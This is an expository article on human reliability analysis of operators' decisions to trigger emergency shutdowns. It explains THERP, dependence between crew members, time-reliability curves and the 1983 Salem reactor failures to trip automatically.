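# Human reliability analysis of decisions to trigger emergency shutdowns

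## The human part of an emergency shutdown

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying how people can fail at a task in a technical system and estimating how likely each failure is. Analysts first developed it for nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations, and have since applied it to aircraft, railways, chemical works and oil platforms. One task it covers is the emergency shutdown, which brings a dangerous process to a safe state before it causes damage. Some shutdowns are automatic. Others depend on a person to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide that it justifies stopping, and act in time.

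The best-known emergency shutdown is the reactor trip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Scram* uses "trip" and "scram" for the same event, in which a reactor stops abruptly, usually because control rods have moved quickly into the core. The rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. In a refinery or chemical plant, a shutdown closes the valves that feed the unit, cuts the fuel to its heaters and may release pressurized gas to a flare, which burns it. On a floating drilling rig, a long pipe called the riser connects the rig to the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the seabed. In an emergency disconnect, the crew start a sequence in which blades in the preventer cut the drill pipe and seal the well, and the riser then unlatches so that the rig can move away.

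### Automatic and manual shutdown

A protective system is equipment that detects a dangerous state and brings the process to a safe one, or warns people to do so. An emergency shutdown, or trip, is automatic if the protective system starts it from its own measurements and manual if a person starts it. Reactors have both. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* describes a protection system that can produce either kind of trip and consists of instruments, a logic cabinet, trip breakers and the control rods. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, which covers two reactors planned for the South Texas Project, describes four redundant divisions of sensors and logic for the automatic trip and two divisions of manual controls for the operators.

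Automatic shutdown systems need some protection against false alarms. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a common arrangement in which four switches monitor the water level in the reactor vessel, two in trip channel A and two in trip channel B. The reactor trips only if at least one switch in each channel signals low water, so a single failed switch can neither cause a false trip nor prevent a necessary one.

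Designers leave some emergency stops to people partly because people can weigh evidence that does not reduce to a number. A level switch works only because "low water" is a number. Gauges that disagree, an unfamiliar vibration, or a well that returns slightly more drilling mud than the crew pumped in can also signal danger, but no threshold separates these cleanly from harmless disturbances. A threshold low enough to catch every bad case would also stop the plant on many ordinary days. False trips interrupt production, and a rig that disconnects needlessly may leave cut pipe in the well.

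A false trip still has consequences when a person takes over the decision. Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann, who wrote the field's standard handbook, gave an example in their 1980 draft for the NRC of operators who deliberately loosen equipment setpoints because management has harshly penalised them for shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary.

People also serve as backup. If automation fails, an operator with a separate button may still be able to trigger the shutdown. The value of this backup depends partly on how fast the accident unfolds. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, point out that some aircraft and train accidents unfold in seconds, too fast for any human response to succeed, while most light-water reactors give their operators minutes to hours to respond.

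### Five conditions for a successful stop

The human link in a stop mechanism consists of people noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. Five things must be true for a manual trip to work.

1. Nobody has disabled the stop. A technician who forgets to reconnect a trip circuit after a test can defeat a shutdown weeks before anyone needs it.
2. Someone notices the danger.
3. Someone understands it well enough to see that it calls for a stop.
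4. Someone with access to the control decides to stop.
5. That person works the right control in time.

Call these conditions A (the stop is available), N, U, D and W. The probability of a successful stop is then

P(stop) = P(A) × P(N | A) × P(U | A, N) × P(D | A, N, U) × P(W | A, N, U, D)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The third factor, for example, is the chance that someone understands the danger, given that the stop is available and someone has noticed the danger. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability and assumes nothing about independence. An analyst goes wrong by putting the wrong numbers into it, typically numbers from situations in which the earlier conditions did not hold.

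If each of the five factors is 0.99, the product is about 0.95, so the chain still fails about one time in twenty. If the crew would decide to stop only 70% of the time and the other four factors stay at 0.99, the product falls to 0.67. Even if better alarms, better training in diagnosis and a better button made those four factors perfect, the product would rise only to 0.70, because it cannot exceed its smallest factor.

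The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) uses nearly the same split. It divides a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, with coordination between teams as a fifth function. These divisions are based on an earlier NRC review of research on human cognition. The analyst estimates the chance of failure at each function, assuming the earlier ones succeeded, then multiplies the chances of success and subtracts the product from 1 to get the overall probability of cognitive failure, Pc. A separate term, Pt, is the probability that the action takes longer than the plant allows even when people work at a normal pace and make no mistakes. The total probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). If Pc is 0.05 and Pt is 0.02, the crew fails about 6.9% of the time. In the five-condition formula,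 pressing the wrong button and running out of time both count as failures at W.

Condition A has no counterpart among those mental functions, because the person who disabled the stop may have gone home long before the emergency. Reactor analysts put such errors in a separate category that also includes miscalibrated instruments and equipment that maintenance crews did not restore to service. Forester and colleagues think these errors seldom contribute much to the loss of equipment, since tests after maintenance catch most of them. But they add that such hidden errors have played a large part in serious accidents, often by confusing the people who later had to respond.

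An operator can meet the third condition, "understands", without a full diagnosis. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, the American nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could respond to temperatures, pressures and levels without first identifying the fault. An operator with such a procedure only needs to recognise that the plant has met the procedure's condition for a trip. This makes U easier to satisfy but does not guarantee it. Forester and colleagues cite studies in which the procedures contained hidden assumptions about the order in which symptoms appear, and real events do not always follow that order.

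The conditions can fall to different people, as they did in a takeoff that nobody stopped. In January 1982 an Air Florida Boeing 737 left Washington National Airport in icy weather and crashed into the 14th Street Bridge; only five people survived. Ice on a pressure probe had made the engine instruments show more thrust than the engines were producing. The aircraft accelerated slowly, and the first officer noticed the anomaly and spoke up. The crew had the means to stop, but the captain, who held the decision, did not understand what the odd readings meant. He overruled the warning and continued the takeoff.

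### Measuring human failure

The basic quantity in HRA is the human error probability (HEP), the number of failures at a task divided by the number of opportunities to fail, in a given context. If simulator crews met 200 situations that called for a manual trip and failed to trip in 4 of them, the HEP would be 0.02. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives typical values for skilled actions of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Real counts are scarce, so analysts base many HEPs on judgement or on data from similar tasks, and attach a range to them. In Swain and Guttmann's notation, "0.01 (0.002 to 0.02)" means a best estimate of 0.01 and about a 10% chance that the true value lies outside that range.

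A performance shaping factor (PSF) is a feature of the situation, such as time, stress, training or display design, that raises or lowers an HEP. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) includes a table from the American Institute for Research that treats the size of the lettering on a label as one such factor. The table gives a success probability of 0.9997 for lettering at least a fifth of an inch high and 0.9994 for lettering an eighth of an inch high, so the smaller lettering doubles that contribution to error from 3 to 6 in 10,000. According to Boring, some methods use only one PSF, the time available, and others use as many as 50.

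HEPs are inputs to a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the probabilities of equipment and human failures to estimate the probability of an accident. The analyst lays out a sequence of events in which each step either succeeds or fails. In a reactor PRA, the sequence might start with a broken coolant pipe, followed by the emergency pumps starting and the operators switching the emergency cooling to recirculation when its tank runs low. The probability that the pumps fail comes from engineering data, and the probability that the operators fail is an HEP. The corresponding figure for protective equipment is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protective function does not work when needed. An automatic trip that fails to respond to one in every 1,000 real demands has a PFD of 0.001.

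Analysts also divide human failures into errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is a failure to take a required action, such as not tripping the plant when the pressure passes the limit. An error of commission is a wrong action, such as turning off a cooling pump that the reactor needs. In their draft for the NRC, Swain and Guttmann classify an action taken too late as an error of commission, although its effect on the plant is the same as that of no action.

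The distinction matters because HRA has always handled omissions better than errors of commission. An analyst can list the actions a plant requires and estimate how often people will miss them, but can't list every harmful thing a person might do instead. Swain and Guttmann called such extra actions the weak link in the method, and almost thirty years later Forester and colleagues still found that analysts made only limited evaluations of errors of commission. For shutdowns, this leaves a gap at the first condition, because disabling a protection is usually an act of commission, often done for what seems a good reason at the time.

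### The operator as backup

Suppose that an automatic trip has a PFD of 0.001 and that an operator who watches the same process would fail to trip it by hand one time in ten. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that both fail on one demand in 10,000. The correct expression is

P(both fail) = P(automation fails) × P(human fails, given that automation failed)

and 0.1 belongs in it only if the operator does no worse on the days when the automation has failed. Two failures are independent when knowing about one does not change the probability of the other. Otherwise there is dependence between them.

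The automatic trip and the operator do not fail independently if both rely on the same faulty sensor. If a level gauge sticks at "normal" while the water falls, the automatic trip does not fire, and the operator who looks at the same gauge sees no reason to act. If every failure of the automation came from that gauge, and the operator had no other evidence, the second factor would be 1. Both would then fail on one demand in 1,000, the same rate as the automation alone.

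The risk also rises when the shared gauge causes only some of the automation's failures. If it accounts for half of them, the operator's conditional failure probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the probability that both fail is 0.00055, more than five times the naive estimate. If it accounts for only a tenth, the conditional probability is 0.19, and the probability that both fail is still nearly double the naive estimate.

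People's expectations of one another can also create dependence. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, note cases in which teams were meant to check each other's work and each wrongly assumed that the other had done the check. They also point to some evidence that people take less care when a system has more safeguards. Early HRA treated the operator as another component, like a valve or a microchip, which misses this effect because a valve works no differently when a second valve backs it up. Under the NRC method's guidance, no opportunity to correct an error is truly independent of the error.

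Designers can reduce this dependence by giving the operator evidence that does not rely on the failed part, such as a reading from a separate sensor of a different type, or an alarm that sounds when a trip signal goes out but the rods do not move. The conditional probability may then be close to 0.1 or even lower. But an analyst has to show this for the particular plant by tracing what the operator would see for each way the automation can fail.

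### Origins of the field

In the early 1950s, engineers at Sandia Corporation, a contractor for the American nuclear weapons programme, began estimating how far human error degraded a weapon system. Swain, a human-factors specialist there, presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a symposium in 1962. Boring recounts that Swain's group spent the rest of the decade collecting error data, mainly to support weapons assembly. Swain and Guttmann then did the human reliability analysis (HRA) for WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which was the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methodology but called some of its calculations "indefensible", and the commission told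 its staff to use PRA with caution. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The study had identified both small losses of coolant and operator error as risks, and interest in it revived. Over the next decade researchers produced many new HRA methods. Many of these addressed misdiagnosis, whereas the earliest work had dealt mostly with skipped steps and misread dials. Swain and Guttmann published the final version of their THERP handbook in 1983. A 2009 review that Boring cites counted 39 distinct methods, and THERP remained the most widely used.

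## How THERP calculates the chance that an operator fails

THERP treats an operator's job as a series of small steps. The analyst lists the steps, looks up a probability of error for each, adjusts it for the conditions of the emergency and the chance that someone catches the error, and combines the results. The probabilities come from Sandia National Laboratories' 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) turned the handbook into a working procedure. It uses the tables of the final edition, which differ from those of the 1980 draft and come with a new model of diagnosis.

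### From a procedure to an event tree

The analyst first visits the plant, where operators explain the task until the analyst could perform it, or at least follow everything an operator does. The analyst then writes a task analysis, a table that breaks the task into single actions. For each action, the table lists the equipment, its location, the signals that guide the operator and the errors that seem likely.

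Bell and Swain's worked example is a small leak of reactor coolant. One step of the emergency procedure requires the operator to throttle four valves whose switches sit together on a panel. Because one line of the procedure covers all four, an operator who forgets one will forget them all, so the analysts list only one error of omission in the table. Coloured tape sets the group apart, so the operator is unlikely to go to the wrong group. But a similar switch sits beside the last of the four, so the analysts add an error in which the operator throttles three of the right valves and operates the neighbouring switch by mistake.

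The next step is to draw these errors as an HRA event tree. The diagram starts at the top of the page and forks at each action, with success on the left limb and failure on the right. As in the five-condition formula, each probability is conditional on what happened before it. If any single error defeats the task,

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the probability of one error.

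Only some errors cause the task to fail. In the leak example, the tree for the control room has 27 possible errors. The engineers who model the plant judged that 9 would cause the system to fail and 16 would not. They set the other two aside for separate study because both concerned the emergency cooling valves, and the accident at Three Mile Island had shown how much harm an error with those valves could do.

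### Nominal probabilities and adjustments

For each error the analyst finds the closest match in the handbook and takes its nominal HEP, the value for ordinary working conditions. Bell and Swain's example uses these among others:

| Error | Nominal HEP | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a step in a written procedure of more than ten steps, with no boxes to tick | 0.01 | 3 |
| Choosing the wrong control among similar ones told apart only by labels | 0.003 | 3 |
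| Choosing the wrong control when the panel groups controls by function | 0.001 | 3 |
| Misreading a value on a chart recorder | 0.006 | 3 |
| Misreading a value on a digital display | 0.001 | 3 |
| Missing one particular alarm when ten are sounding | 0.05 | 5 |

The error factor expresses the uncertainty in a nominal HEP. The handbook usually treats the nominal HEP as the median of a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail towards high values. Dividing the median by the error factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying the median by it gives the 95th. For selecting the wrong control from a group of similar ones, these percentiles are 0.001 and 0.009.

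A probabilistic risk assessment usually needs the mean, which is higher than the median because of the distribution's long upper tail. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the natural logarithm of the error factor divided by 1.645. With an error factor of 3, a median of 0.003 gives a mean of about 0.0037. With an error factor of 10, the mean is more than two and a half times the median. An analyst who uses medians in place of means will therefore understate the risk, most of all where the uncertainty is greatest.

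The nominal values assume a plant in normal operation, a crew under no unusual stress, no protective clothing, and licensed staff with at least six months in the post. The first two assumptions don't hold in an emergency. Under moderately high stress, the handbook doubles the HEPs of experienced staff for step-by-step tasks, which need one well-defined action such as turning a switch. It multiplies them by five for dynamic tasks, which require the operator to make decisions or track several things at once. The multipliers for novices are higher. In the leak example, Bell and Swain also double the HEPs for an operator who has to wear protective clothing outside the control room, reasoning that heat, isolation and discomfort make people hurry. Together, the two doublings raise the nominal HEP for forgetting a set of valves from 0.01 to 0.04. Bell and Swain concede that doubling twice may be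 too pessimistic for some analyses.

For other features of the plant, the analyst uses judgement to adjust the HEP within its bounds. For example, the analyst moves it towards the upper bound if the labels on a panel are unusually poor, and towards the lower bound if they are unusually good.

### Where the numbers came from

Most of the handbook's error probabilities are extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that demand similar behaviour, such as reading a dial or picking one switch from a row. The draft edition of *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) lists its sources as nuclear plants and their simulators, process industries, industrial and military records, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. Its discussion of extreme stress includes a section headed "The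 Data Problem".

Even where somebody did count errors, the estimates depend on expert judgement, because an expert had to decide that assembling a weapon is similar enough to operating a valve to use the same error probability. The uncertainty bounds are also judgements, and Bell and Swain warn against reading them as statistical confidence limits. They also note that many of the handbook's HEPs are identical. Values such as 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, each about three times the last, recur from table to table, as one would expect if experts had chosen an order of magnitude rather than measured error rates.

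Better data were hard to get because the errors are rare. At a rate of 0.003, researchers would need more than 3,000 opportunities to see ten errors, and they would have to repeat this for each type of control and level of stress. Swain had expected others to do this work. He told Boring in 2008 that the lack of research had disappointed him, and that he had always said the tables were "not written in stone".

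In the draft, Swain and Guttmann thought their numbers adequate for comparing different equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". A comparison can be right even if the absolute values contain a good deal of error, provided that the error affects both sides about equally. An estimate that an operator will fail to stop a reactor once in 80 attempts is itself an absolute value, so its error does not cancel out in this way.

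### Dependence and recovery

Most control rooms have more than one person in them, and a second operator may catch the first one's mistake. THERP gives credit for this but reduces it for dependence. If N is the probability that the second person would fail when acting alone, the handbook gives five values for the probability of failure once the first person has failed:

| Dependence | Probability that the second person also fails |
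|---|---|
| Zero | N |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 |
| Complete | 1 |

The formulas are easier to understand as mixtures. The formula for moderate dependence equals 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × N, which describes a colleague who goes along with the first person's error one time in seven and otherwise checks independently. The colleague goes along one time in twenty at low dependence and half the time at high dependence. However careful the second person is, the conditional probability never falls below 1/20 at low dependence, 1/7 at moderate and 1/2 at high. When N is 0.01 or less, Bell and Swain allow the analyst to skip the formulas and use 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5.

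These floors prevent unrealistically small results. If three people each miss an error with probability 0.01, and their misses are independent, one error in a million gets past all three. With moderate dependence between each person and the next, about one in 4,400 does. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, warn that regulation creates a temptation to drive HEPs lower, which they say is not realistic.

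The weak point in this calculation is the choice of dependence level. Bell and Swain say there are no fixed rules for it. The handbook suggests high dependence between two control room operators, and low to moderate dependence between them and the shift supervisor. In the leak example, one operator spends most of the time on the telephone, directing a colleague elsewhere in the plant. The analysts judge that this operator would still notice about half of the other operator's errors, which corresponds to high dependence. Another analyst could reasonably disagree, and changing the level from high to moderate cuts the estimate by more than two-thirds.

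In THERP, a recovery factor is anything that gives people a chance to correct an error before it does harm, such as a colleague or an alarm. Analysts usually leave recovery out of the first calculation, since it can only lower the probability of failure. If a sequence looks unimportant without recovery, they don't need to study it further.

In Bell and Swain's leak example, both recovery and design reduce the chance of failure. The control room crew fails with probability 0.082, even with the second operator's help. An alarm that reminds the crew to respond when a water tank runs low reduces this to 0.073. Replacing a chart recorder with a digital display and redrawing a hard-to-read graph has a larger effect, reducing it to 0.042.

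### A manual trip after the automatic trip fails

Suppose a reactor has passed a trip limit, the automatic trip has not responded, and the crew has to trip the reactor by hand. The tree needs two forks, one for diagnosis and one for choosing the control. A full analysis would also include the error of skipping the trip step in the procedure.

In this example, the crew has a 0.01 probability of failing to diagnose the situation. In the handbook, this probability depends mainly on how much time the crew has. It already covers everyone in the control room, so the analyst must not reduce it again for a second operator.

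The other error is a slip, in which an operator who means to trip the reactor uses the wrong control. An operator at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made such a slip in 1985, pressing the wrong buttons during an emergency. The nominal HEP is 0.003 if the trip control sits among others that look like it. Bell and Swain would let the analyst leave this error out if the control stands apart, has its own shape and carries a clear label.

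Multiplying by 5 for stress gives 0.015. Moderately high stress would only double the HEP if working the switch were treated as a step-by-step task, which it is when considered alone. The analyst can justify 5 by treating the trip as part of a dynamic task, in which the operator is also checking whether the rods have moved, watching several readings and deciding what to do about the failed automation.

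A second licensed operator, the shift supervisor, is watching. With moderate dependence, the supervisor misses the slip with probability

(1 + 6 × 0.015)/7 = 0.156

and the probability that one makes the slip and the other misses it is 0.015 × 0.156 = 0.0023. The slip matters only if the diagnosis was right, so the total is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0023 = 0.0123

or about one failure in 81 attempts. The other levels of dependence give these results:

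| Dependence | Supervisor misses the slip | Slip goes uncorrected | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |
| Low | 0.064 | 0.0010 | 0.011 |
| Moderate | 0.156 | 0.0023 | 0.012 |
| High | 0.508 | 0.0076 | 0.018 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.0150 | 0.025 |

If the two people were independent, the slip would go uncorrected about once in 4,400 attempts. With moderate dependence, it goes uncorrected about once in 430, ten times as often. This raises the total failure probability by only a fifth, to 0.0123, because diagnosis contributes 0.01 of it. For the same reason, reducing the disputed stress multiplier from 5 to 2 lowers the total only to 0.0109, and a better-placed button or a third observer cannot bring it below 0.01.

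The result can go into the expression for the operator as backup. If the automatic trip has a PFD of 0.001, the trip and the operator both fail on about one demand in 81,000. But the handbook's diagnosis model starts when the crew receives a compelling indication that something is wrong. A stuck gauge shared with the automatic trip may leave the crew without that indication, in which case the model's 0.01 does not apply.

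### Slips and refusals

THERP works best for errors made by a trained operator following a written procedure, who may skip a line, misread a dial or reach for the wrong switch. The tables cover these errors directly, and the analyst can trace each one to a feature of the panel or procedure that someone could change. The method also requires the analyst to write down every assumption, so critics can identify the specific numbers they dispute.

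THERP is much less useful for estimating how often a crew deliberately chooses not to shut down. The tree for the manual trip has a fork for understanding and a fork for working the control, but none for a crew that understands the danger, knows where the button is and decides to wait. If such a crew waited one time in twenty, the total would rise from 0.012 to 0.062, and the new fork would contribute more than all the others together. The handbook has no table that gives this probability. Bell and Swain acknowledge that there was little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making, and that these can have a considerable impact on the assessment.

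THERP excludes sabotage and assumes that all staff act in what they believe are the plant's best interests. This assumption still allows for people who depart from a procedure because they think it is unnecessary or that their own way is safer, more economical or more efficient. An operator who delays a trip to avoid a costly shutdown fits this description. THERP can include the delay in an event tree but has no data for estimating its probability.

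Defenders of THERP usually argue that Swain built it for tasks with written procedures, and that a good procedure removes much of the choice. If the written rule is to trip at a stated pressure, an operator who has rehearsed it has little to decide. Bell and Swain argue that for some plant upsets, well-rehearsed rules effectively eliminate initial indecision, and that the analyst should then focus on how good the rehearsal is. Boring adds that the handbook does discuss cognition, context and errors of commission, and that later methods started from those discussions.

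This defence holds for a reactor trip with a clear numerical limit. It is weaker for shutdowns that designers leave to people because the danger can't be reduced to a number. In those cases, procedure writers can only instruct the operator to use judgement, and the tables leave out the quality of that judgement. Even where a clear rule exists, someone has to be willing to follow it when stopping is expensive.

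### Present use

Kelly and Boring report that analysts no longer use HRA event trees widely and tend to put human errors straight into the event trees and fault trees of the plant model. They still recommend HRA event trees for showing the order of actions and the chances of recovery. Other parts of THERP are still used in newer methods, including the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program, a simplified version that Swain produced in 1987, and the later SPAR-H method.

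Plants still use the original THERP too. *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (Kancev and Hausherr, 2025) describes how the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland chose it for both diagnosis and execution when updating its human reliability analysis during a move of its risk model to new software. Kancev and Hausherr value THERP's detail and its long record across industries, but they describe its data as judgement plus sparse measurements, largely from the 1960s and mostly from outside the nuclear industry. They also consider its diagnosis curve too simple, because it depends on time and only a few other factors and gives little insight into why a crew might go wrong.

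To test how much the diagnosis method matters, one study re-estimated the failure probabilities of 25 operator actions. It kept THERP for the execution part but replaced the diagnosis part with a method that estimates response times from simulator measurements or expert judgement. The calculated frequency of core damage for the whole plant fell by about 33%, although the individual estimates moved in both directions. For one action the probability of failure fell from 0.014 to 0.0034, and for another it rose from 0.0045 to 0.053. The choice of diagnosis method alone can therefore change one action's estimate more than tenfold. The comparison cannot show which method is more accurate, because that would require observations of real crews.

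## How available time and working conditions change the estimate

In the manual trip example, the 0.01 chance of a failed diagnosis applies to a crew with about 20 minutes to work out what is happening. The handbook gives 0.1 for 10 minutes and 0.001 for 30. With everything else unchanged, the total chance of failure is about 0.10 with 10 minutes and 0.003 with 30. Changing the stress multiplier or the dependence between the two operators affected the total far less.

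### Time-reliability curves

A time-reliability curve plots the probability that a crew has not yet responded correctly against the time since the first clear sign of trouble. The idea is older than nuclear PRA. Kelly and Boring note that in 1969 the US Air Force developed a technique for modelling the probability of error as a function of time.

One minute after a compelling signal, THERP's diagnosis curve gives a failure probability of 1. The probability falls to 0.1 at 10 minutes, 0.01 at 20 and 0.001 at 30. The error factor at these points is 10, so the range at 20 minutes runs from 0.001 to 0.1. The analyst can use the upper bound for a harder diagnosis or the lower bound for an easier one. For the less severe cases at the Gösgen plant, Kancev and Hausherr use a lower curve, which reaches 0.0001 at 40 minutes. They use that value as the minimum for all diagnosis estimates.

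The alternative they tested against THERP, the Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments method (HCR/ORE), starts from how long crews take to respond. It treats response times as lognormal:

P(no response by t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/T50)/σ)

Here T50 is the median response time, σ is the spread of the logarithms of the response times, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given value.

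Suppose that half of all crews respond within 4 minutes and that σ is 0.6. About two-thirds of crews then respond between 2.2 and 7.3 minutes. For a 10-minute limit, ln(10/4) is 0.916, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.53. Since Φ(1.53) is 0.937, about 6% of crews have not responded in time. The same calculation for other limits gives:

| Minutes available | THERP nominal diagnosis curve | Lognormal curve, median 4 minutes, σ = 0.6 |
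|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | between 1 and 0.1 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.0037 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 |

The two curves are close at 10 minutes but differ by a factor of 30 at 60 minutes. The lognormal figure for 60 minutes is an extrapolation that no simulator programme could check, because researchers would have to observe hundreds of thousands of crews to see one that slow. Even at 20 minutes, the result depends heavily on σ. Raising σ from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the failure probability from 0.0037 to 0.037 without changing the median response time.

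Analysts can get the median from simulator runs at their own plant, from the estimates of its operators, or from the Electric Power Research Institute's experiments at similar plants. They then adjust it for working conditions:

T50 = nominal median × (1 + k₁)(1 + k₂)(1 + k₃)

The three coefficients stand for experience, stress and the quality of the displays and controls. Insufficient experience and a serious emergency each have a coefficient of 0.44. Together they raise a median response time of 4 minutes to 8.3 minutes, which raises the chance of missing a 20-minute limit from 0.0037 to 0.071. An advanced crew and an excellent interface each have a coefficient of −0.22. None of these conditions changes σ, so in this method a bad display slows every crew by the same percentage. A display that misled only a few crews would widen the spread of response times.

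The median response times help explain why the Gösgen estimates moved in both directions. The action whose failure probability fell to a quarter has an adjusted median of 1.2 minutes, while the one whose probability rose more than tenfold has a median of 111 minutes. THERP's curve depends on the number of minutes available, regardless of how long the crew typically needs, whereas HCR/ORE's lognormal curve depends only on the ratio of the available time to the median. HCR/ORE is therefore better suited to comparing quick and slow actions, provided that the medians are right. However, outsiders cannot check the assumption that response times are lognormal, because the data from the original experiments are not public.

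### What a curve leaves out

Both curves approach zero as the available time grows. Kancev and Hausherr point out that HCR/ORE therefore assumes diagnosis will not fail given enough time. It also leaves out errors of commission, such as promptly taking the wrong action.

A crew with a wrong diagnosis may not be slow at all. It may have settled on an explanation in the first minute and then read each new gauge in the light of it. Other crews understand the danger and wait on purpose. If a fraction q of crews will not trip the plant however long they have, the formula becomes

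P(no trip by t) = q + (1 − q)(1 − Φ(ln(t/T50)/σ))

With q at 0.05 and the same median and spread as before, the failure probability at 20 minutes is 0.053 instead of 0.0037. At 60 minutes it is still 0.05. An analyst who relied on the original curve would conclude that the extra 40 minutes reduced the failure probability by a factor of more than a thousand.

Simulator runs are a poor way to measure q, since a trip in a simulator costs the company nothing. Some newer methods at least include the behaviour explicitly. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) lists ways in which a reactor crew can fail, including dismissing critical data, ending the search for data too early and delaying implementation. Each type of failure has its own decision tree, with probabilities that a panel of experts estimated.

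ATHEANA, an NRC method for finding situations in which a wrong action looks right, also covers deliberate delay. *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events* (Dawson, 2007), which compares three methods, summarises ATHEANA's guidance that operators may put off an action with a bad consequence, especially when colleagues have almost repaired the equipment that would make it unnecessary. Analysts using the method also consider a crew's informal rules. Dawson's examples are "beat the automatic system when practical" and "wait for the automatic system before taking action". A crew that habitually waits for the automation will lose time before a manual trip if the automation fails.

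### Two manual trips at Salem

In February 1983, the automatic trip failed twice in four days at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. According to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, this was the first time that a US commercial reactor had failed to trip automatically on a valid signal. The NRC's *Issue 75* notes that a failure to trip can rupture the reactor's cooling system. But both events happened at low power, and each time the operators tripped the reactor by hand before any damage occurred.

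On 22 February the reactor was at 20% power during a startup when it lost part of its electrical supply. The loss disabled equipment and indicators and set off many alarms. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) found that the operators took 20 to 30 seconds to assess the plant and start a manual trip. The operator told to trip the reactor was unfamiliar with the switch, pulled its handle off, and had to put it back before the trip would work. By coincidence, the water in a steam generator had just fallen low enough to require an automatic trip. The manual trip followed about 3 seconds after the automatic one failed.

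The plant's staff did not notice the failure until 26 February, when questions from the NRC led them to re-examine a computer printout. By then they had restarted the plant with the same defective breakers.

The second failure came on 25 February, at 12% power. Water in a steam generator again fell below the trip level, the breakers again stayed closed, and this time the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand. Two panels showed that the protection system had signalled a trip, but the operators did not understand the panels or fully trust them. In interviews, they could not say whether a red light on the status panel meant that the system had signalled a trip or that a breaker had opened. They tripped the reactor because they concluded from their own assessment of the plant's condition that it needed to stop. They took about 30 minutes to recognise that the protection system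 had failed.

They had some reason for their distrust, because tests after the event showed that a very brief signal could light the alarm panel without fully starting a trip. An alarm there therefore did not prove that the reactor should have stopped. The NRC called the response on 22 February "prompt and fully satisfactory" and judged the one on 25 February reasonable, given the gaps in the crew's procedure and training.

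The operators met the third of the five conditions, understanding, because they saw that the plant needed to stop. They did not realise that the equipment meant to stop it had failed. They understood enough to shut the reactor down but not to prevent the second event. Someone who had recognised the first failure could have kept the plant shut down until the breakers were fixed.

The operators' success also depended on the equipment. The automatic signal worked through an undervoltage device in each breaker, and both devices had jammed because their parts were worn and poorly lubricated. The manual switch operated the same devices but also energised a separate coil that could open the breaker. If the switch had worked only through the undervoltage devices, the operators could have noticed the problem, understood it and decided to act just as quickly, but the reactor would have kept running.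 The plant's owners later connected the automatic signal to the second coil as well.

In these events, the measured response time depends heavily on when timing starts. The crew responded about 3 seconds after the failed automatic trip on 22 February and 25 seconds after it on 25 February. But the 22 February response came 20 to 30 seconds after the first disturbance, which is similar to the response time on 25 February. An analyst who pooled the times of 3 and 25 seconds would find a large spread between crews that mostly reflects the coincidental timing of the failed automatic trip.

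The curves in the table would have predicted failure. In the NRC's worst analysed case, a total loss of the water supply to the steam generators, the crew must trip the turbine within about 90 seconds. For that limit, THERP's diagnosis curve gives a failure probability close to 1, and the lognormal curve with a 4-minute median gives 0.95. Neither curve describes a rehearsed response to familiar instruments. If the median were 25 seconds, with the same σ of 0.6, the chance of missing the limit would be about 0.016. But two events are too few to establish a median, and the Salem crews did not face the worst case.

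Two successful manual trips are too few to settle the failure rate. The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of how close the two events came to damaging the reactor core, uses a default probability of 0.1 that operators fail to trip the reactor by hand. At that rate, crews would succeed twice in a row 81% of the time. Even if crews failed half the time, they would succeed twice in a row 25% of the time. The analysis puts the chance of core damage at 0.0023 for each event. Every accident sequence in that total includes the 0.1, so replacing it with 0.01 would cut the estimated chance of core damage tenfold.

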